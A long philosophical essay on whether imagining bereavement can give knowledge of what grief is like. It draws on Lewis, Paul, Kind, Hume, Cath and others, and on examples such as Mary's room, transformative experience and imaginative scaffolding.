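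Nanay's account also covers kinds of experience, which are a problem for Lewis and Nemirow. Most people know what wine tastes like, but nobody can imagine the taste of wine in general, only of a particular sort. It is unclear how many sorts a person must be able to imagine. One is too few, all of them is too many even for a sommelier, and a large sample might be unrepresentative because every wine in it comes from the same valley. Nanay instead requires that a person be able to distinguish any experience of the kind from any experience not of that kind. Someone with a superb palate who sips Sonoma Valley Pinot Noir for the first time can distinguish that sip from everything else, but cannot yet tell Sonoma Pinots from other wines. Likewise, Mary learns what one shade of red is like when she sees her first rose, but learns what red in general is like only much later.

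By this standard, a woman whose husband has just died knows what *this* grief is like, but not necessarily what grief is like. She may need several losses before she can tell grief for a friend from a spell of low spirits. The woman in the armchair would have to be able to tell grief from dread, loneliness and self-pity, and she is unlikely to have learned that from one evening of tears. Nanay's requirement is useful here because the main doubt about her evening is whether she mistook another feeling for grief. But it may be too strict, since many bereaved people cannot tell whether they are grieving, depressed or just exhausted, and few of us would conclude that they don't know what grief is like.

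Nanay is more lenient about names. Someone who has never tasted vegemite or marmite might imagine both tastes accurately and always tell them apart, but have the two names the wrong way round. Nanay says this person knows what each tastes like and has only mislabelled them. So if the woman had imagined grief itself, could tell it from everything else, and called it "dread", Nanay would say she knew what grief was like. Grzankowski and Tye, whose Mary gets the labels on her paint tins wrong, would not say this.

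### Coleman's argument that the abilities rest on something else

Coleman thinks that arguments over such cases are deadlocked because each side reports different intuitions. Coleman therefore grants, for the sake of argument, that Mary gains only abilities, and asks what people need to acquire such abilities.

Lewis compared knowing what an experience is like to using chopsticks, Nemirow to wiggling one's ears, and Mellor to riding a bicycle. Nobody can learn these skills from books alone, and nobody finds that mysterious or suspects that the books omit a non-physical fact. Coleman replies that people learn them by getting to know new feelings. A beginner on a bicycle falls off, tries again, and gradually matches one feeling with toppling and another with staying upright. After that she can watch the road instead of checking that the horizon is level. A skilled ear-wiggler uses a mirror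 to find out how her ears feel when they move in circles. Coleman argues that in each case the learner has to know how something feels before she has the ability, so that knowledge cannot consist in the ability.

Learning what red is like may give someone an ability, but Coleman argues that this leaves open whether they also learn a truth, since the ability may depend on knowing one. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson go further, arguing that knowing how to do something is itself a kind of knowing that something is so.

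Coleman's examples show that experience comes first, which Lewis already accepted. They do not clearly show that *knowledge* of the experience comes before any ability. A beginner who matches today's wobble with yesterday's is already recognising it, and recognition is one of the abilities Lewis lists. Lewis could say that the first thing she learns about the feeling is an ability. Still, Coleman's order of explanation sounds right about grief. A widow would naturally say that she can imagine grief so well because she knows what it was like. It would be odd for her to explain that knowledge by her ability to imagine it.

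### What a person keeps after the feeling ends

Conee suggested combining the two views. People know what an experience is like while they have it by being directly aware of it, and they keep that knowledge afterwards by keeping Lewis's abilities. Cath develops this into what he calls the retention hypothesis, and notes that a person can accept it without accepting the ability hypothesis. On this proposal, Mary can know what seeing red is like while she looks at the tomato, even if she cannot visualise red, and the widow at the film does not lose her knowledge just because she is laughing.

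Cath adds that to keep knowing an *answer* to the question of what an experience is like, a person must also be disposed, when they call the feeling to mind, to judge correctly that *this* is how the experience feels. An old man might still be able to summon a desolate feeling from his childhood but no longer connect it with his mother's death. He would still know the feeling, but he would no longer know what it was like to lose her.

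Cath also argues that to remember how something felt is to imagine it accurately while being related in the right way to one's own past experience of it. A widow who remembers her grief and a woman who imagines grief with equal accuracy could therefore be imagining very similar things. The widow's imagining counts as remembering because of her history, which the other woman does not share.

A person can also have some of these abilities without the others. Cath imagines someone who cannot recall the theme song of *The Electric Company*, an old television programme, but would recognise it instantly on hearing it again. He doubts that any one of Lewis's abilities is necessary in every context, and thinks recognition alone is sometimes enough. But he treats the ability to imagine as special, because people can use it at will when they are not having the experience, and can use it to help decide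 whether to have the experience again.

The retention hypothesis describes the usual way of gaining lasting knowledge of a feeling, which is to have the feeling first. If the woman felt the quality of grief itself during her evening, she could retain her knowledge of it this way. Otherwise, she has nothing to retain, and she can have the abilities only if imagination gave them to her in some other way, as Lewis thought neurosurgery might.

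### Whether the bereaved keep their knowledge

The philosopher Barbara Montero argued in 2020 that some of this knowledge does not last. According to Cath, she says she can remember that labour pains hurt but not what they felt like. She distinguishes memory for how something feels, which she calls qualitative memory, from memory of particular events. She can imagine the sound of a Chopin prelude without remembering the piano recital she gave when she was ten. With pain, she thinks, people may remember that it came on suddenly and got worse, but they cannot bring back the feeling. She grants that they recognise a pain when it returns, but thinks this is too little for knowledge, so on her view people know what pain is like only while they are in pain.

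If grief worked in the same way, a widow would not know ten years later what her first weeks had been like, and she would have little advantage over someone who had only imagined them. But Montero's argument does not directly extend to grief. Coninx (2020), in *Pain, Amnesia, and Qualitative Memory*, notes that Montero distinguishes bodily pains from "social pains" such as grief and loneliness. Montero says people cannot recall a basic "ouch" that all bodily pains share, which is distinct from their location, strength and unpleasantness. Grief has no obvious counterpart to this. A widow might be able to recall the longing of those weeks but not the shock.

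The evidence about labour pain is also less clear than Montero suggests. In a study by Terry and Gijsbers, women's reports of the pain's intensity stayed fairly consistent over time, but the words they chose to describe its quality varied a good deal. Montero takes this as a sign that the feeling itself is lost. Coninx replies that the words came from a standard questionnaire about the sensory, emotional and evaluative sides of pain, which Montero sets aside. Coninx also doubts that pain is a special case. Coninx cannot summon the smell of fish or the taste of cheesecake at will, but can feel an itch just by imagining one.

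Coninx, Ling and McCarroll, in *The Heterogeneity of Pain Memory and Pain Amnesia*, conclude that how well people can recall feelings depends on the person, the kind of feeling and the reminders available. They cite research suggesting that women can vividly recall labour pain when they watch recordings of their own labour. Similarly, a widow who cannot recall her grief at her desk may find that a coat in the wardrobe or an old voicemail brings it back.

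She may not be *remembering* her grief, however. Koo (2026) argues that when recollection makes people feel pain, it causes a new pain rather than retrieving the old one. This is even easier to believe of grief than of labour, because the widow's husband is still dead, whereas the birth is over, and she may simply be grieving again. If the new feeling has the same quality as the old, she is again acquainted with that quality, whether or not this counts as memory. But grief may change over ten years, and what she feels on hearing the voicemail may differ from what she felt in the first week. She would then be like Tye's Mary a week after seeing the rose, who still knows roughly what that sort of red is like but has forgotten the exact shade.

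Cath rejects Montero's claim that being able to recognise a feeling is not enough for knowing what it is like. He argues that people who have just eaten still know what hunger is like, even if they cannot call up the feeling, because they will recognise it when it returns. By the same reasoning, a widow who can no longer call up her first weeks of grief may still know what they were like, provided she would recognise the feeling if it came back. The woman in the armchair may imagine a bereavement far more vividly than the widow can recall hers, and still find the real feeling unfamiliar when it comes.

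## Whether imagination can reach a kind of experience one has never had

Lewis thought neurosurgery could give people the ability to imagine a feeling they had never had. The woman in the armchair has only her memories to work from, so whether she can imagine what grief is like depends on how far imagination can go beyond what a person has already felt. L.A. Paul argues that imagination cannot show us what some of the most important experiences in life are like. Amy Kind thinks it often can, at least for people who are good at imagining and work at it.

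### Paul's argument

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches someone something she could not have learned without having it. Some are also personally transformative, meaning they change what the person most cares about. Tasting durian, a pungent tropical fruit, doesn't change what people most care about, but it teaches them how durian tastes. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science repeats Paul's descriptions of durian as smelling like dead rats and as a fruit that people either love or despise. Someone who has only read these descriptions still doesn't know how durian tastes or whether she will like it.

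In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015), Paul uses ordinary Mary as her model. Mary is still in her black-and-white room and cannot project from the experiences she has had to what seeing red would be like, so she also doesn't know whether red will delight or frighten her. Even if she knew that she would feel joy, she would not know what it is like to feel joy while seeing red. The same could be true of grief. A widow may warn a woman who has never grieved that she will feel guilty, and the woman has felt guilty before, but never as part of grief.

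Paul thinks that people who have never had a child are in Mary's position. They have not seen and touched their own newborn, or gone through the exhaustion, the hormonal changes and the attachment that come with it. Other people's descriptions do not help, because a comparison is useful only to someone who already knows one side of it. Hearing that Vegemite tastes like Marmite does not help someone who has tasted neither. Looking after a niece teaches someone how to change a nappy, but in Paul's view it differs from parenthood in the respects that matter. Paul doubts that a woman could learn enough even from a perfect duplicate of herself who had the child first and reported back. Imagination fails too, because it can draw only on the same past experience. Paul allows that someone might guess correctly how good or bad parenthood will be for her, but only by luck.

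Paul raises the question because people often decide whether to have a child by imagining life with one, and she argues that they cannot choose rationally this way. Few people choose to be bereaved, but her claim about what people can know beforehand does not depend on having a choice. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists losing a loved one as an example of a transformative experience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, nobody can predict what the death of someone close will feel like, even when they know it is coming.

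Paul's claim is about what human beings can actually do. In her *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (2019), she describes the need for experience as a physical necessity, so Swamp Mary is no objection to her claim. The claim also covers only new *kinds* of experience. Anyone who has eaten strawberries knows well enough what eating the next one will be like, even though it may be sharper than the last.

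### Which experiences are new

Kind (2018), in *What Imagination Teaches*, first questions whether Paul can say which kinds of experience are new. She imagines a seasoned climber who has been up Half Dome, Mount Whitney and Kilimanjaro, and who is used to ice axes, crampons and oxygen masks. People who have climbed Everest often say that it changed their lives and that nobody can fully understand it beforehand. But this climber has already done dangerous climbs, exhausting climbs and climbs that pushed her to her limit, so the only new kind of experience Everest would give her seems to be *climbing Everest*. If that counts as a kind, then eating this particular strawberry seems to count as one too.

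Kind expects Paul to reply that climbing Everest is not epistemically transformative. She also admits that borderline cases, such as trying canary melon for the first time after eating other melons, do not rule out clear ones. But bereavement is harder to classify than a first taste of durian, since someone who has grieved for a father may or may not already know the kind of grief that follows a partner's death.

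Paul might respond to this as she did to another critic, Elizabeth Harman, who had argued that caring for a much younger sibling gives a person some evidence of what parenthood is like. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul replied that Harman may in that case have known what becoming a parent is like, because she had already had the transformative experience. That reply is reasonable for one person. But if Paul gave it whenever someone turned out to have known in advance, it would become true by definition that nobody can know what a new kind of experience is like before having it. The woman could not then use the claim to find out whether her evening had shown her what grief is like, because she would need to know that already to tell whether grief was new to her.

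### Hume's missing shade

David Hume, in *Of Ideas, their Origin, Composition, Connexion, Abstraction, &c*, the first part of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), distinguishes "impressions", which include sensations and emotions, from "ideas", their fainter copies in thought. People can have complex ideas of things they have never come across, as Hume does when he imagines a city with golden pavements and ruby walls. But he holds that simple ideas, which have no parts, are copies of simple impressions. Nobody, he writes, can form a just idea of the taste of a pineapple without having tasted one. He also describes a case that he presents as an exception to his theory, in which someone forms a simple idea of a thing he has never experienced.

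Hume describes a man who has seen every shade of blue except one. If someone arranges the other shades from deepest to lightest, the man will notice a gap where the missing one belongs. Hume thinks the man could imagine the missing shade, and that few people would disagree. He also thinks the case is too unusual to justify changing his theory.

If the man can imagine the missing shade, it is because the shades form a series and he knows the ones on either side of the gap. Someone who has never tasted pineapple has no such series of tastes to work from.

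Kind's method of imaginative scaffolding extends this idea to much more complicated experiences. A person starts with experiences she has had, then adds to them, takes things away and changes them. Someone who has hiked other trails in Joshua Tree and seen pictures of oases can work out what the hike to the Lost Palms Oasis there is like without having done it. A shopper who has left her paint samples at home can imagine each sofa against her newly painted wall. Nagel mentioned the same operations, but denied that they could show him what it is like to be a bat. Paul can accept the examples of the hike and the sofa, because neither involves a new kind of experience.

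### Parental love and the skill of imagining

Kind's main example, having a child, comes from Paul. It is a long experience with many parts, including parental love, whereas the taste of durian is a single sensation. Even if nobody can *feel* parental love before becoming a parent, people have loved their own parents, friends, partners and dogs, and these loves also differ from each other. Kind sees no reason to think that someone who has felt several kinds of love could never imagine another. A person falling in love for the first time might say that it is just what she had always dreamed of. Others find it nothing like what they imagined, but Kind replies that they may just not be very good at imagining.

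Kind argues that imagining is a skill, so the failures of ordinary people are poor evidence of what is possible. She once saw a five-foot-eight street performer in London fold himself into a glass box measuring 17 by 20 by 20 inches, and found it almost impossible to believe even as she watched. She adds that most people hardly try to imagine unfamiliar experiences. They notice how attached their friends are to a new baby, spend a few minutes wondering what it is like, and conclude that they can't imagine it. Her son, by comparison, practised a trick table-tennis serve hundreds and perhaps thousands of times before it worked about one time in three.

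When Kind presented the paper, a few people in her audiences said they had seriously tried to imagine parental love before they had children, and each said they had got it more or less right. This is weak evidence, as Kind would probably agree. People whose efforts had failed may have kept quiet or forgotten them, and years of loving a child could easily change someone's memory of what they had imagined.

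Her better evidence comes from people with unusual powers of imagination. Nikola Tesla designed, altered and ran electrical devices in his head, then gave his workmen the measurements without making a drawing. Temple Grandin, who designs equipment for handling cattle, tests it in her imagination with animals of different sizes and breeds and in different weather, and corrects her mistakes before anyone builds it. Cattle handlers doubted her designs even when they saw the plans, but the equipment worked as she had predicted. In 2006 the origami artist Satoshi Kamiya made an eight-inch dragon with a thousand overlapping scales, which took more than forty hours to fold. He used no software, and says he pictures the finished figure and then unfolds it in his mind, one piece at a time.

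Kind has continued to defend this view of imagination, and titled her 2025 presidential address to the Pacific Division of the American Philosophical Association "Imaginative Optimism". In *Imagination is not escapism, it brings us closer to reality* (2026), she argues that people rely on the skill of imagining for their hardest decisions and for understanding others, and that it weakens without use. She cites the decline in reading for pleasure, which has nearly halved in two decades, as one sign that people are using it less. Ismael, in *Experience, Transformation, and Imagination*, also argues that Paul's strict definition leads her to miss a more interesting question: how people can educate their imagination about themselves.

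If Kind is right that the skill is weakening, ordinary people's failures are even poorer evidence of what a practised person could do. But the woman in the armchair is presumably an ordinary person, and she tried for one evening.

### Building bereavement from smaller losses

Kind works through the example of love, but her method ought to apply to grief too. Suppose nobody close to the woman has ever died. She was badly homesick at nineteen, a man she had lived with for four years left her when she was twenty-seven, and her dog died two years ago.

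She starts with homesickness, because she remembers how the ache of missing people came up in the middle of ordinary days, sometimes brought on by the smell of toast. She recalls that ache and changes its object from her family to her partner. But when she felt it, at nineteen, she had not lost anything. Her parents answered the telephone, her bedroom was as she had left it, and she had a ticket home for Christmas. She can suppose that this time there is no ticket, but she is still remembering an ache she felt when she was going home in December.

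The breakup helps her imagine her partner's death, because the man never came back. She also remembers the habits that outlasted the relationship, such as buying bread that only he ate, and how odd it was to have a summer with no plans. But he had chosen to leave. Much of what she felt was humiliation and jealousy, and for months she hoped that he would ring. She has to leave those feelings out. She also has to add sorrow for what her partner would lose by dying, which she did not feel for the man because he was alive and well.

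When the dog died, nobody had rejected her and she had no telephone call to hope for. For weeks she listened for claws on the kitchen floor, and she felt guilty about having waited too long to call the vet. She was sorry for the dog as well as for herself. But she still has not lost anyone with a place in her life like her partner's. The dog did not know her mother, argue with her about films or expect to grow old with her. Her partner also sat up with her on the night the dog died, but in the bereavement she is trying to imagine, she would have lost the person she would turn to for comfort.

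She might never have thought of that last point without going through the dog's death in detail, and each step has brought her closer to imagining bereavement. But so far she has only some remembered feelings and a list of corrections to them. She still has to combine them in the right proportions and imagine them lasting for months. Hume described a similar problem with Paris. He had seen the city, but did not think he could form an idea of it with all its streets and houses in their true proportions.

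She will also have left things out without noticing. Arpaly, in *What is It Like to Have a Crappy Imagination*, argues that people fail to imagine each other's lives largely because small facts never occur to them. If a giraffe drank coffee, the coffee would be cold by the time it reached the stomach, which is obvious once someone points it out. A child from a rich family probably won't realise that a poor child can fail a course because her parents can't afford crayons. Bereavement must be full of such facts. The woman may not have thought about telling the dentist's receptionist, or about the first form that asks for her marital status. Widows can tell her about many of these. Arpaly's explanation partly supports Kind, because if it is right, much of what experience teaches is detail that a person could in principle have learned beforehand.

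### Whether the parts make the whole

Paul's description of love gives reason to doubt that the woman can rearrange feelings in this way. In the *Précis* she describes being in love as a blend of emotion, belief and desire. Sensations contribute to the feeling, but nobody can separate their contribution from the rest. If homesickness is a blend too, the woman cannot remove the expectation of going home and keep the same ache. Without that expectation, the ache might have felt different from the start.

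This makes scaffolding harder but does not show that it is impossible. Flavours blend too, and in *The Compatibilist Imagination*, an interview with Richard Marshall, Kind says that an expert cook can read a new recipe and imagine how the dish will taste. She also borrows a comparison from the philosopher Paul Churchland. Trained musicians can imagine how an unfamiliar chord will sound if told its notes, and can name the notes in a new chord when they hear it. Untrained listeners usually hear the same chord as a single sound without parts. Churchland suggested that colours, which seem to have no parts, might likewise have an inner structure that nobody has yet learned to notice. If they do, Mary might be able to imagine red using experiences she has already had.

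Kind admits that this involves a lot of "ifs", and she does not claim to have shown that Mary can imagine red. In the interview she says she is torn about the case, because she doesn't see why Mary could not train herself to do it but also suspects that the physical story about colour leaves something out. She adds that if Mary is an exception, Paul's argument loses most of its practical importance, because few of the experiences people have to decide about are like seeing colour for the first time.

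Grief seems more like a chord than colour does. A new widow may feel it as one overwhelming thing and only later be able to tell the longing from the fear. But a musician who imagines a new chord knows its notes and has also learned, from hearing thousands of other chords, how notes change each other when they sound together. A woman imagining the loss of her partner may know longing, guilt and disbelief separately, but she has had very little experience of how they combine. Someone who has been through several losses therefore has an advantage, even if none of them was the loss of a partner.

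Some experiences may have no parts. Hume's shade of blue shows that imagination might still reach such an experience if the person knows others close to it on either side. Mary has seen only black, white and grey, so she knows no colours on either side of red. If grief for a partner includes a simple quality that the woman has never felt, she is probably somewhere between Mary and Hume's man, because she has felt things that resemble it. Unlike the man, who has to fill a gap between two shades he knows, she has to imagine something beyond the worst loss she has ever had.

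### Whether an image can teach anything new

Jean-Paul Sartre thought that people can find in a mental image only what they have already put there, so an image teaches them nothing. Ludwig Wittgenstein similarly observed that people are not surprised by what they imagine. Kind, who quotes both, rejects the conclusion, arguing that imagination can draw on past experience and still lead to new knowledge.

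Grandin's tests support Kind on this. She puts the equipment and the cattle into the imagined scene, then discovers a fault that she did not knowingly put there. The woman made a similar discovery when she realised that her partner would not be there to comfort her. She already knew everything she needed to work this out, but she had not put it together. Yet she learned a fact about her situation. Sartre's objection is more troublesome for the feeling itself, because it is unclear how rearranging familiar feelings could produce a new one.

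Hume held that thinking of a colour never makes anyone see it, but that emotions mostly arise from ideas. When someone remembers a past pain, the idea of it can produce a *new* feeling of aversion or fear. Spaulding, in *Imagination Through Knowledge*, notes that deliberately imagining the death of a loved one causes considerable distress. So the woman may not need to build grief out of old feelings, because imagining the loss in enough detail might produce a feeling she has never had before. However, the emotions Hume lists here are desire, aversion, hope and fear, so she may again feel dread and not grief.

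Kind leaves open whether scaffolding produces the quality of the real experience. In a footnote, she asks whether someone who learns by imagination what romantic love is like has exactly the same quality occur in them. She says that many people find this implausible, that she does not know what might happen instead, and that she hopes to return to the question. This leaves a large gap in her argument because, on the acquaintance view, whether imagination can teach someone what an experience is like depends on whether the quality occurs.

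Kriegel's *Imagination, Modal Knowledge, and Modal Understanding* gives imagination a more modest role, arguing that people can know by reason alone that a flying pig is possible but need imagination to grasp this directly. Kriegel is writing about possibility, but something similar may be true of the woman. She has always known that her partner could die and would not come back. After her evening of imagining, she may understand this better without having learned how grief feels.

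### Checking an imagined feeling

Tesla, Grandin and Kamiya could find out whether they had imagined correctly. Tesla's parts fitted together, Grandin's equipment worked, and Kamiya's paper folded into a dragon. Other people know from these results that the three have the skill. The results must also have helped them acquire it, just as Kind's son could learn from seeing where the ball went after each serve. The woman could imagine her partner's death every evening for a year without finding out which attempt came closest. She might become more fluent and confident without becoming more accurate.

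The University of Arkansas' *Critique of first argument against the thesis* points out that even Hume's example is hard to check. If the man later sees the missing shade and says it is the one he imagined, he is comparing it with a memory of what he pictured, and seeing the real shade may have altered that memory. The same doubt applies to people who say that love is just what they had always dreamed of. It would also apply to the woman if she were widowed and said she had known all along what it would be like.

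She can practise on feelings that are easier to check. Before her partner goes away for a fortnight, she can write down how she imagines the flat will feel on the third evening, then compare that with what she feels at the time. If she is usually right, she has some reason to trust herself about larger things. But this tests her only on familiar kinds of feeling, and Paul's claim is about unfamiliar ones.

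Kind complains in her interview with Marshall that philosophers expect too much of imagination. Perception, memory and other people's testimony sometimes mislead us, but nobody concludes that they are useless. This is a fair point against anyone who demands certainty from the woman. But people can usually correct a mistake of perception by looking again, and she has no similar way to check what she imagines, because the bereavement has not happened.

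The difficulty of checking also makes it hard to rule out luck. Two women might both imagine grief accurately, one by chance while listening to a sad song, and the other by working from earlier losses over several weeks and correcting herself as she went. Paul would presumably say that neither knows what grief is like. That seems too harsh on the second woman, who had a reason for each step. Still, she knows what grief is like only if her method tends to be accurate for feelings like grief, and while her partner is alive she has little evidence that it is.

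Spaulding argues that imagination can suggest ideas, but that people need other mental capacities to evaluate them before the ideas count as knowledge. *The Epistemic Imagination Revisited* is also sceptical that imagination has a distinctive power to provide knowledge of particular facts about the world. Kriegel mentions the chemist August Kekulé, who said that a daydream about a snake biting its tail led him to the structure of benzene. The evidence he gave for that structure was about chemical compounds, not the daydream. Kind says that her argument does not depend on whether imagination justifies the knowledge or only suggests it. She leaves that question open and is concerned with whether people can get the knowledge.

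If imagining grief gives the woman only a guess at what it might be like, she needs something to check the guess against, and the best evidence available is what bereaved people say. Arpaly warns that people tend to trust their imagination over good testimony. A new father may hear from everyone that he will get no research done in the first few months, and not take it seriously because he can picture himself working while the baby sleeps. If the woman has imagined weeks of weeping, and a widow tells her that at first she mostly felt numb and kept losing her keys, she should believe the widow and change what she imagines. She can rule out many mistakes by repeating this with other widows. But like Marianna with her slides, she would still have to guess which of several feelings they meant.

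## The view that imagination gives partial knowledge

A woman who has imagined her partner's death, questioned several widows and corrected her mistakes has presumably learned something about bereavement, but she does not know what the widows know. It seems wrong to say simply that she knows what bereavement is like or that she doesn't, and Cath's answer is that she may know in part.

### Why this knowledge might come in degrees

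People often say that nobody can know what an experience is like without going through it, yet they read books hoping to find out. Cath (2018), in *Knowing What It Is Like and Testimony*, discusses *What It Is Like to Go to War*, which the Vietnam veteran Karl Marlantes wrote partly for young people thinking of enlisting. The philosopher Nancy Sherman has never been to war but has interviewed hundreds of veterans. It would be strange to say that she has learned nothing about what war is like, or to say without qualification that she knows. Someone who has read many widows' memoirs is in a similar position with grief.

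Other knowledge of this kind comes in degrees. In an example of Cath's, Marama knows in part why the Roman Empire fell, because she knows some of the reasons. She knows it better than Ari because her answer includes more of them, though neither of them half-knows any single fact. People talk about experiences in the same way. Someone just diagnosed with cancer knows only in part what living with it is like, and someone who has been through years of treatment knows it better.

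Kind (2021), in *Bridging the Divide*, suggests avoiding the word "knowledge", because philosophers usually treat knowledge as all-or-nothing, and saying instead that people can partly *understand* an experience they have not had. Cath replies that the difficulty remains, because it is just as natural to say that Mary, in her black-and-white room, doesn't understand what seeing red is like.

The abilities to imagine and recognise a feeling also come in degrees. Lee, in *Knowing What It's Like*, describes Ms. Scarlet, who has lived in a room like Mary's. Her captors give her five minutes with a hundred labelled colour chips in different shades of red, then test her on them without the labels. At first she confuses scarlet with vermilion and crimson. After a hundred daily visits she almost always gets it right. If she learned on the first day all there was to learn about how scarlet looks,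 her later improvement is hard to explain. Lee concludes that at first she knew only approximately what seeing scarlet was like.

Lee adds that knowing something approximately does not always count as knowing it. Someone who knows only that a seminar starts this afternoon does not know when it starts. How exact the knowledge must be depends on the occasion. A student at a strict military academy, for example, needs a more exact time than someone dropping in on a casual discussion. This explains the divided reaction to Sherman. The woman, too, may know approximately what bereavement is like, even though it would be wrong in most conversations to say she knows.

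### Gold, silver and bronze

Cath distinguishes three grades of this knowledge. In each, a person knows a truth of the form "this is a way it feels". With *gold* knowledge, she gets her concept of the feeling by attending to her own experience of the thing in question. With *silver*, she gets it by attending to different but relevantly similar experiences of her own. With *bronze*, she knows the truth without drawing on her own feelings in either way.

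Suppose a widow, who has gold knowledge of bereavement, describes in a memoir how she turned to tell her husband something and then remembered that he was dead. A friend who has been through a divorce and the death of a dog reads this and recalls how, after the dog died, she would start calling him for his walk. She thinks that widowhood must feel partly like *that*, and if she is right, she has silver knowledge. A student who has never lost anyone or anything important reads the same page and gains only bronze knowledge. He learns that widows can forget for a moment and then remember, and that remembering hurts, but he can't connect this with anything he has felt.

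Cath takes the idea of using one's own feelings as *samples* from the philosopher Kendall Walton. Someone who can't describe the colour of a curtain can hold up a scrap of cloth and say the curtain was like this. The friend does the same with a feeling. Walton discusses feelings a person has at the time, and Cath extends the idea to remembered and imagined ones. A scrap may match the curtain's colour but not its weight, and the friend's memory of the dog may match the jolt of remembering but not what the widow feels a minute later. The friend could also try to imagine widowhood directly, by scaffolding from her own losses.

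Knowing "*a* way it feels" is modest knowledge, since bereavement can feel many ways and the friend may know only one of them. Bronze knowledge can also be more or less complete. Cath compares someone who has studied only the painful feelings of war with someone who has also studied the elation that soldiers can feel in combat. Similarly, a reader who knows that widows may laugh at the funeral knows more about bereavement than one who has read only about the weeping.

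A higher grade does not guarantee a better imagining. Someone with severe aphantasia, a lack of mental imagery, may imagine a room they have often been in less well than someone who has only seen a photograph of it. Similarly, the friend may be able to call up the jolt more accurately than a woman widowed thirty years ago. Cath also considers a *platinum* grade for people who are currently having the experience. He treats the medals as a useful rule of thumb, but thinks how well people can imagine and recognise a feeling is a better guide to how much they know.

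### A truth that brings abilities with it

This fits Cath's general theory, on which knowing what an experience is like is knowing a truth in a way that enables a person to imagine the feeling, to recognise it, and, when she does either, to judge correctly that this is how the experience feels. The theory keeps the answer condition and also explains why the experience condition seems so plausible, since experience is, as Lewis said, the best teacher of these abilities.

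Cath argues that people expect other kinds of knowledge to bring abilities too. James knows that a bookshop is on Flinders Street, but he doesn't know his way around Melbourne and couldn't find it. Anyone lost in the city with him would say that he doesn't know where the shop is. The philosopher Katherine Hawley pointed out that people often look for someone who knows something because they want a job done, rather than to get the information themselves. Cath imagines a head chef who needs a deputy while she is on holiday. She wants someone who can taste when a dish has too much salt, so a cook who has only read about salt is no use to her. A man whose wife has just died may likewise want the company of someone who will recognise the state he is in.

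If the abilities are what matter, it may not matter how a person got them. In one of Cath's examples, a usually reliable source tells Mary that a cupboard contains thousands of envelopes, each holding a red sheet of paper. In fact all but one of the sheets are green, but by luck she opens the envelope with the red one and thinks, correctly, that this is how it feels to see red. Philosophers commonly deny that a belief is knowledge if it is true only by luck, but Cath thinks Mary knows what seeing red is like, at least when the question is whether she could now fetch someone the red paint. By the same reasoning, a woman who imagines grief accurately by luck might know what grief is like, at least when the question is whether she could later recognise it in herself.

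Lee explains the degrees of knowledge through *phenomenal concepts*, which let people think about what an experience is like. The concept "my favourite mental state" might pick out the taste of coffee, but it doesn't let anyone think about how coffee tastes. Most philosophers assume that having a phenomenal concept puts a person in a position to know what the experience is like. Lee holds that these concepts vary in how precisely they characterise an experience.

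Lee compares three experts on colour. Professor Rainbow can imagine scarlet vividly. Professor Gray sees only in shades of grey, but by trying to imagine scarlet as some sort of colour, he can tell that seeing it is more like seeing grey than like hearing a trumpet. Professor Black has never had any visual experience. Lee thinks Gray grasps scarlet better than Black does, but much less well than Rainbow. The friend with the dog is better placed than Gray, because her losses probably have more in common with the widow's than grey has with scarlet.

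Cath says that his theory can accommodate Lee's concepts but does not need them. He also points out that nobody imagines a complex experience all at once. Someone remembering a visit to Tokyo might picture a crowded crossing and then the quiet back streets. He counts grieving as a complex experience too. The friend's knowledge of bereavement can therefore be partial in two ways. She may be unable to imagine some parts of it, and she may be able to imagine others only roughly. Cath accepts that, in practice, people may need to have an experience first if it has no parts.

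### What memoirs and novels add

A widow's memoir cannot give the friend the abilities directly. Werner (2023), in *Tell me, how does it feel?*, compares such a book to an instruction manual for the reader's imagination. The author describes what she felt in a given situation, and the reader recalls each feeling from her own past and combines them as the book describes. How much the reader learns depends on how many of the feelings she has already had, how detailed the descriptions are, and how closely she follows them. If it works, she learns what the loss was like for the author, though she may still be wrong about what such a loss would be like for herself.

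Knowing the parts is not enough if the reader doesn't know how they go together. Aumann argues in *Art and the Limits of Imagination* that novels, films and songs can help by reminding people of feelings they have had and then showing how to combine them. The friend might imagine the jolt of remembering and the relief of an undisturbed evening on different days, until the memoir describes a widow who felt guilty because she had both within an hour.

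Novels can do some of this too. Kind (2023), in *Fiction and the Cultivation of Imagination*, argues that they give readers practice by presenting a wider range of lives than most people meet and by describing what the characters think and feel, which readers would otherwise have to guess. Julia Langkau objects that this makes the practice too easy. Just as a child who rides with training wheels never learns to balance, a reader who has direct access to a character's thoughts doesn't learn to work out a real person's feelings from what she says and does. Kind replies that novels vary a good deal in how much they reveal. Langkau's objection also matters less for someone who wants to imagine her own possible bereavement than for someone trying to tell from a widow's face what she is feeling.

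Werner nevertheless thinks novels are a weaker source than memoirs, because novelists have reasons to depart from what real people felt. George Saunders, for example, based a sexist barber in a short story on a man from his town. After some weeks he became dissatisfied with the story because he thought a short story needs something to change, though he observed that such men often stay as they are in real life. A novelist might similarly let a widow recover by the last chapter because the plot needs an ending. But memoirs need endings too, so the difference is probably one of degree. Werner allows that a novel can still show what such an experience *could* be like for someone.

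### Imagining across a wide gap

Some people doubt that any of this helps when two lives are very different. Kind quotes the poet Claudia Rankine, who says there is "no mode of empathy that can replicate the daily strain" of knowing that one can be killed simply for being black. Rankine is talking about white liberals who feel bad about black suffering for a while.

Cath can agree with Rankine, since knowing something about a strain doesn't require replicating it. Aumann helps explain why replication fails. Some circumstances are hard because people can't get away from them, and others because they wear people down day after day, and a ninety-minute film can't reproduce either. Bereavement is hard in both ways, whereas the woman in the armchair can stop imagining whenever she likes and find her partner in the next room.

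Kind argues that many pessimists show only that imagining across such gaps is extremely hard. The philosopher George Yancy says that white people "can't or don't" empathise with black people, but also that black people have had to learn how the white world works. If people can cross the gap in one direction, racial difference alone does not make understanding impossible. There is a similar imbalance between the widow and her friend, because the widow remembers having a living husband but her friend has not been widowed.

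Erick Ramirez argues that race, gender and class shape how each person experiences an event, so a virtual-reality simulation shows its users at most what the event would be like for *them*. Cath accepts this but denies that users therefore learn nothing about other people. Two members of an LGBTQIA+ student group may differ in class, race and temperament and still find much in common when they talk about coming out to their families. Similarly, one widow may have nursed her husband for years, while another may have been widowed at thirty by a car crash. If such differences ruled out even partial knowledge, these two women could not understand each other either.

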